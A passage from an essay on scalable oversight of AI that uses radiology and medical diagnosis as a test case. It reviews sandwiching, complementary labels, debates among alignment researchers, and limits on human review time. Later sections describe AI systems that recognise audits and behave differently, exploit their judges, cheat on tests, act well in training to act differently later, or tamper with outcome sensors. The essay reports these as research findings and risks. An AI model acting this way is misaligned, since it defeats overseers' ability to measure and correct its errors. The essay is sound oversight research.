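| Perfect ground truth | 20 | 45 |
| Radiologists who read every film alone | 135 | 154 |
| Radiologists who accept 80% of the AI's answers unchecked | 51 | 35 |

The radiologists who read alone make more mistakes than the AI, so scoring against their labels makes both methods look much worse than they are, but it still ranks the methods correctly. The AI-influenced labels are more accurate overall but give the wrong ranking, because most of method A's corrections count as mistakes when scored against them. Researchers who relied on these labels would choose the method that leaves more than twice as many errors.

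The experts can therefore help compare oversight methods even if they don't outperform the AI, as long as their errors are independent of it. Measuring how well a method works in absolute terms requires either experts who are better than the AI or outcome labels. Fewer physicians are now better than the AI at diagnosis from case records. Fortune (2026) quotes Arjun Manrai, a senior researcher on the Harvard study, as saying that the AI "eclipsed both prior models and our physician baselines". Specialists may still be able to serve as the top layer, since neither that study nor Microsoft's tested teams of them.

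Several specialists can sometimes replace an expert who knows everything. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses complementary labels, which rule out one answer without saying which is correct. Suppose each patient has one of five diseases, each treated by a different specialist. The hospital shows every case to one specialist, chosen at random, who can say only whether it belongs to her field. If it doesn't, she has ruled out one of the four wrong answers. An AI that is wrong on 20% of cases will have given that particular answer in a quarter of them, or 5% of all cases. The hospital can therefore estimate the error rate as:

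error rate = (number of possible answers − 1) × share of the AI's answers that specialists rule out

Here that is 4 × 5%, or 20%. With 1,000 complementary labels, the 95% confidence interval would be about 15% to 25%, wider than the interval of 17.5% to 22.5% if someone knew every correct diagnosis. The method requires less knowledge from each specialist, but she must still recognise the diseases in her own field without copying the AI.

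Cotra also considered what to do when a model outperforms every expert. One idea was to give AI assistance to both experts and non-experts, then see whether the two groups trained similar models. If they did, the method would no longer seem to depend on the supervisors' knowledge. But the groups could agree because both picked up the same mistake from their AI assistants. Another idea was to use hindsight. Researchers could train one model on the judgments of assisted stock analysts and another on which shares later rose, then compare the two models. A hospital could do the same with radiologists' readings and later biopsies.

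### Objections to the proposal

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that human feedback rewards answers that look good to the people giving it. A fluent, reassuring reply may please patients who can't tell that it overlooks a serious disease. Wentworth expected projects judged only by human feedback to be useless at best, though they could produce impressive demonstrations. Sandwiching was the part of the proposal Wentworth liked, because experts who had taken no part in the training could discover whether answers were good or only looked good. But he gave only a 20% chance that anyone could solve the sandwiching problem across many fields without major new ideas.

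Cotra replied that researchers had not yet put much effort into the problem, so nobody knew how hard it was. Wentworth answered that ordinary business already provides plenty of evidence. A business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know the business will usually write a worse contract together than an owner who understands both. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested giving the supervisor the equivalent of much more time. An owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as the expert, and many copies of an AI might do that studying in small pieces. Wentworth doubted that many short pieces of thinking would add up to one person's long study. In radiology, whether they would probably depends on the question, since a measurement is easier to split off than an expert's impression.

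Later evidence supports Wentworth's concern about feedback. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic learned to exploit its judge. Adding a critic largely prevented this, so the problem may have partial solutions.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, questioned whether GPT-3 contained good medical advice to draw out. It might have learned what is true about a disease separately from what people say about it, in which case training could bring out the true part. Or it might have learned only which statements people tend to make, with no internal distinction between sound advice and nonsense. Supervisors would then have to supply that distinction, which they couldn't do without medical knowledge.

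Demski thought the truth was somewhere in between, and expected that training GPT-3 on people's ratings of its answers would draw out at least some hidden knowledge. Another participant in the discussion suggested that a model could learn a useful medical pattern that no doctor had noticed, such as which patients get severe side effects from a drug, because many patients describe their experiences online.

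Current models' results on HealthBench and on difficult diagnoses make the pessimistic extreme hard to defend for AI in general. But they don't show that GPT-3 already had the knowledge, or that laypeople could have drawn it out, because newer models learned from more data and developers could use experts' judgments to train them.

Charlie Steiner, another participant, thought that medicine might be too easy a test, because developers could train a model on good advice from doctors, who mostly agree about what that is. Experts disagree much more about moral questions, so there is no comparable set of answers to copy. Cotra replied that imitation would not be enough for tasks on which the model could do better than its teachers. This suggests that most medical AI is a poor example of the larger problem until it starts to outperform the physicians who label its data.

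### Comments from Yudkowsky and Hubinger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft of the proposal. Yudkowsky was cautiously more hopeful about it than about most alignment work done elsewhere, but he thought the central difficulty was that researchers could not find GPT-3's medical knowledge among its internal numbers or make the model apply it. He preferred methods that tried to do this over ones that only rewarded or penalised the model's answers.

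Yudkowsky also warned that a method that works in a sandwich may fail on a much more capable system. It may have worked because the model couldn't yet predict what would fool its supervisors, because training had not optimized it very hard, or because the test cases resembled the training cases. Suppose medical students learn to supervise a diagnostic model, and specialists confirm that they did it well. If the next model can predict which false explanations the students will accept, their earlier success is weak evidence that they can supervise it.

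Hubinger worried that researchers would spend most of their effort on details specific to medicine, and thought they could learn more by working directly on getting language models to answer honestly. Cotra replied that a goal of "honesty" might lead them to correct only mistakes that people already notice, whereas working with a model that knows more than its supervisors would force them to face the harder problem. Hubinger found this fairly convincing but still expected the work to involve a lot of irrelevant product engineering.

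MAI-DxO shows why that concern is reasonable. Its panel of simulated doctors improves diagnoses and keeps down the cost of tests, but this doesn't show how someone who can't make those diagnoses should supervise it. An improvement in medical AI would count as progress on Cotra's problem only if it helped a less knowledgeable person recognise when the AI is wrong.

### One person, one answer and too little time

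In everyday use, the two cases are already similar. Zhang and colleagues note that the overseer of a deployed AI is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Researchers call this consultancy, and a radiologist who approves an AI's reading does much the same thing. Debate and other more elaborate methods are still mainly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using these methods in production.

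The same paper found no research on how to extend human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments from automated AI research. Hospitals could provide some of the missing evidence by measuring how many errors radiologists find with one, two or five minutes per film, then using biopsies to determine which errors they missed. The exact numbers would not apply to code review, but they would show how quickly a human check can weaken as volume grows, even when reviewers are well trained and the AI is not trying to hide anything.

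### Lost skill and skill that nobody had

The professional case is easier than the oversight of a much more advanced AI, because the people supervising that AI may never have been able to do its work. Radiologists who no longer read films without AI may lose the ability, but a hospital can keep some of them in practice or retrain others. It also has old films that were labeled before the AI arrived, and its staff know roughly what a competent reading looks like.

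Professionals already have the skill to check the work, which limits what their case can teach us about overseeing advanced AI. If a hospital preserves that skill by having radiologists read 15 films a day alone, it still hasn't shown how to supervise work that nobody has ever been able to check.

Cardiologists have never been very good at recognising structural heart disease on an ECG, so the AI model EchoNext did not make them lose that skill. Researchers could ask cardiologists to supervise an AI's readings using only the ECG and an oversight method, then compare the results with ultrasound. The cardiologists' position would be closer to that of people supervising an advanced AI, but the researchers would still have a ground truth. This would test scalable oversight better than restoring a skill that radiologists had five years earlier.

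### Mistakes that come to light later

A missed tumour often causes symptoms eventually, and the hospital can then correct the label and change the AI. This may be too late for the patient, but it can prevent the same mistake in others. Outcomes are an imperfect check because they come late and follow-up has gaps, but the professional case is still much easier than one in which the first serious mistake is irreversible.

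For this reason, Bowman and colleagues want methods that work on the first attempt. A hospital that corrects its AI each time it finds an error learns little about whether it could have got the system right without those corrections. Cotra raised the further difficulty that a sufficiently capable AI might interfere with the cameras and sensors people use to measure outcomes. An AI that only labels X-rays can influence who gets a biopsy, but it can't alter the tissue under the microscope.

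Researchers can make the professional case more informative by hiding the outcomes at first. They could take films from patients whose diagnoses are now known, have less skilled readers supervise the AI, and reveal the biopsy results only after the readers finish. If they then changed the method, they would need new films for the next test, because the old ones would no longer measure success on a first attempt.

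### Systems that might mislead the checker

An AI that only reads scans has no reason to mislead the radiologist. It gives the same film the same score whether or not anyone will check the result. This makes auditing much easier. If the hospital checks the AI's readings of 300 randomly chosen films and finds no errors, it can infer that the error rate on the others is probably below 1%.

That inference fails if the system can recognise an audit and behave differently during it. The system could answer all 300 test cases correctly and still be wrong on 10% of the rest, and a larger sample of recognisable test cases would not help. General-purpose AI agents have been caught cheating on tests. The model that exploited its judge in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues did not need a human-like wish to deceive, because training rewarded whatever the judge approved.

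Evidence from narrow diagnostic systems is therefore least informative about deception. A method that finds their accidental errors may fail against a system that produces errors its checker is unlikely to notice. Cotra acknowledged that the original proposal did not directly address a similar problem, in which a model behaves well during training in order to act differently later. Hubinger thought a good overseer could mostly avoid being fooled by the training process itself, but probably not by a model that was already deceptive, so researchers should try to prevent deception from developing.

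Narrow medical AI is becoming harder to distinguish from general AI, since systems such as MAI-DxO run on general-purpose language models. If developers trained such a system on physicians' approval, it could learn to write explanations that physicians accept too easily. This would make medical AI harder to oversee but medicine more useful as a test case. Researchers could look for cases in which physicians' approval rises while the system's agreement with biopsies or other outcomes falls.

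### Laws that can keep experts in practice

Medicine and law already have licensing bodies, professional schools and courts. Governments could use them to preserve independent judgment even where hospitals would save money by abandoning it. For example, they could require physicians to record their own answers on a random sample of cases, or fund the public corps of radiologists that Froomkin and colleagues considered. This makes the professional case easier than overseeing advanced AI. Laws can also require AI developers to accept outside testing, but they can't preserve independent human judgment of work that nobody has the skill to judge.

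Existing institutions don't always protect independent checks on AI, though. Negligence law may encourage physicians to follow the AI, and Fortune reports that an AI system in Utah already prescribes medicine without a physician in the loop, although physicians have warned that this could endanger patients. The professional case is informative because AI developers also have to pay for checks that slow their work. If hospitals could not maintain an independent check despite licensing, legal duties and a supply of trained experts, that would be a bad sign for voluntary oversight of advanced AI. Success in hospitals would be weaker evidence that such oversight can work, because AI developers would still have to find people or methods capable of checking advanced AI.
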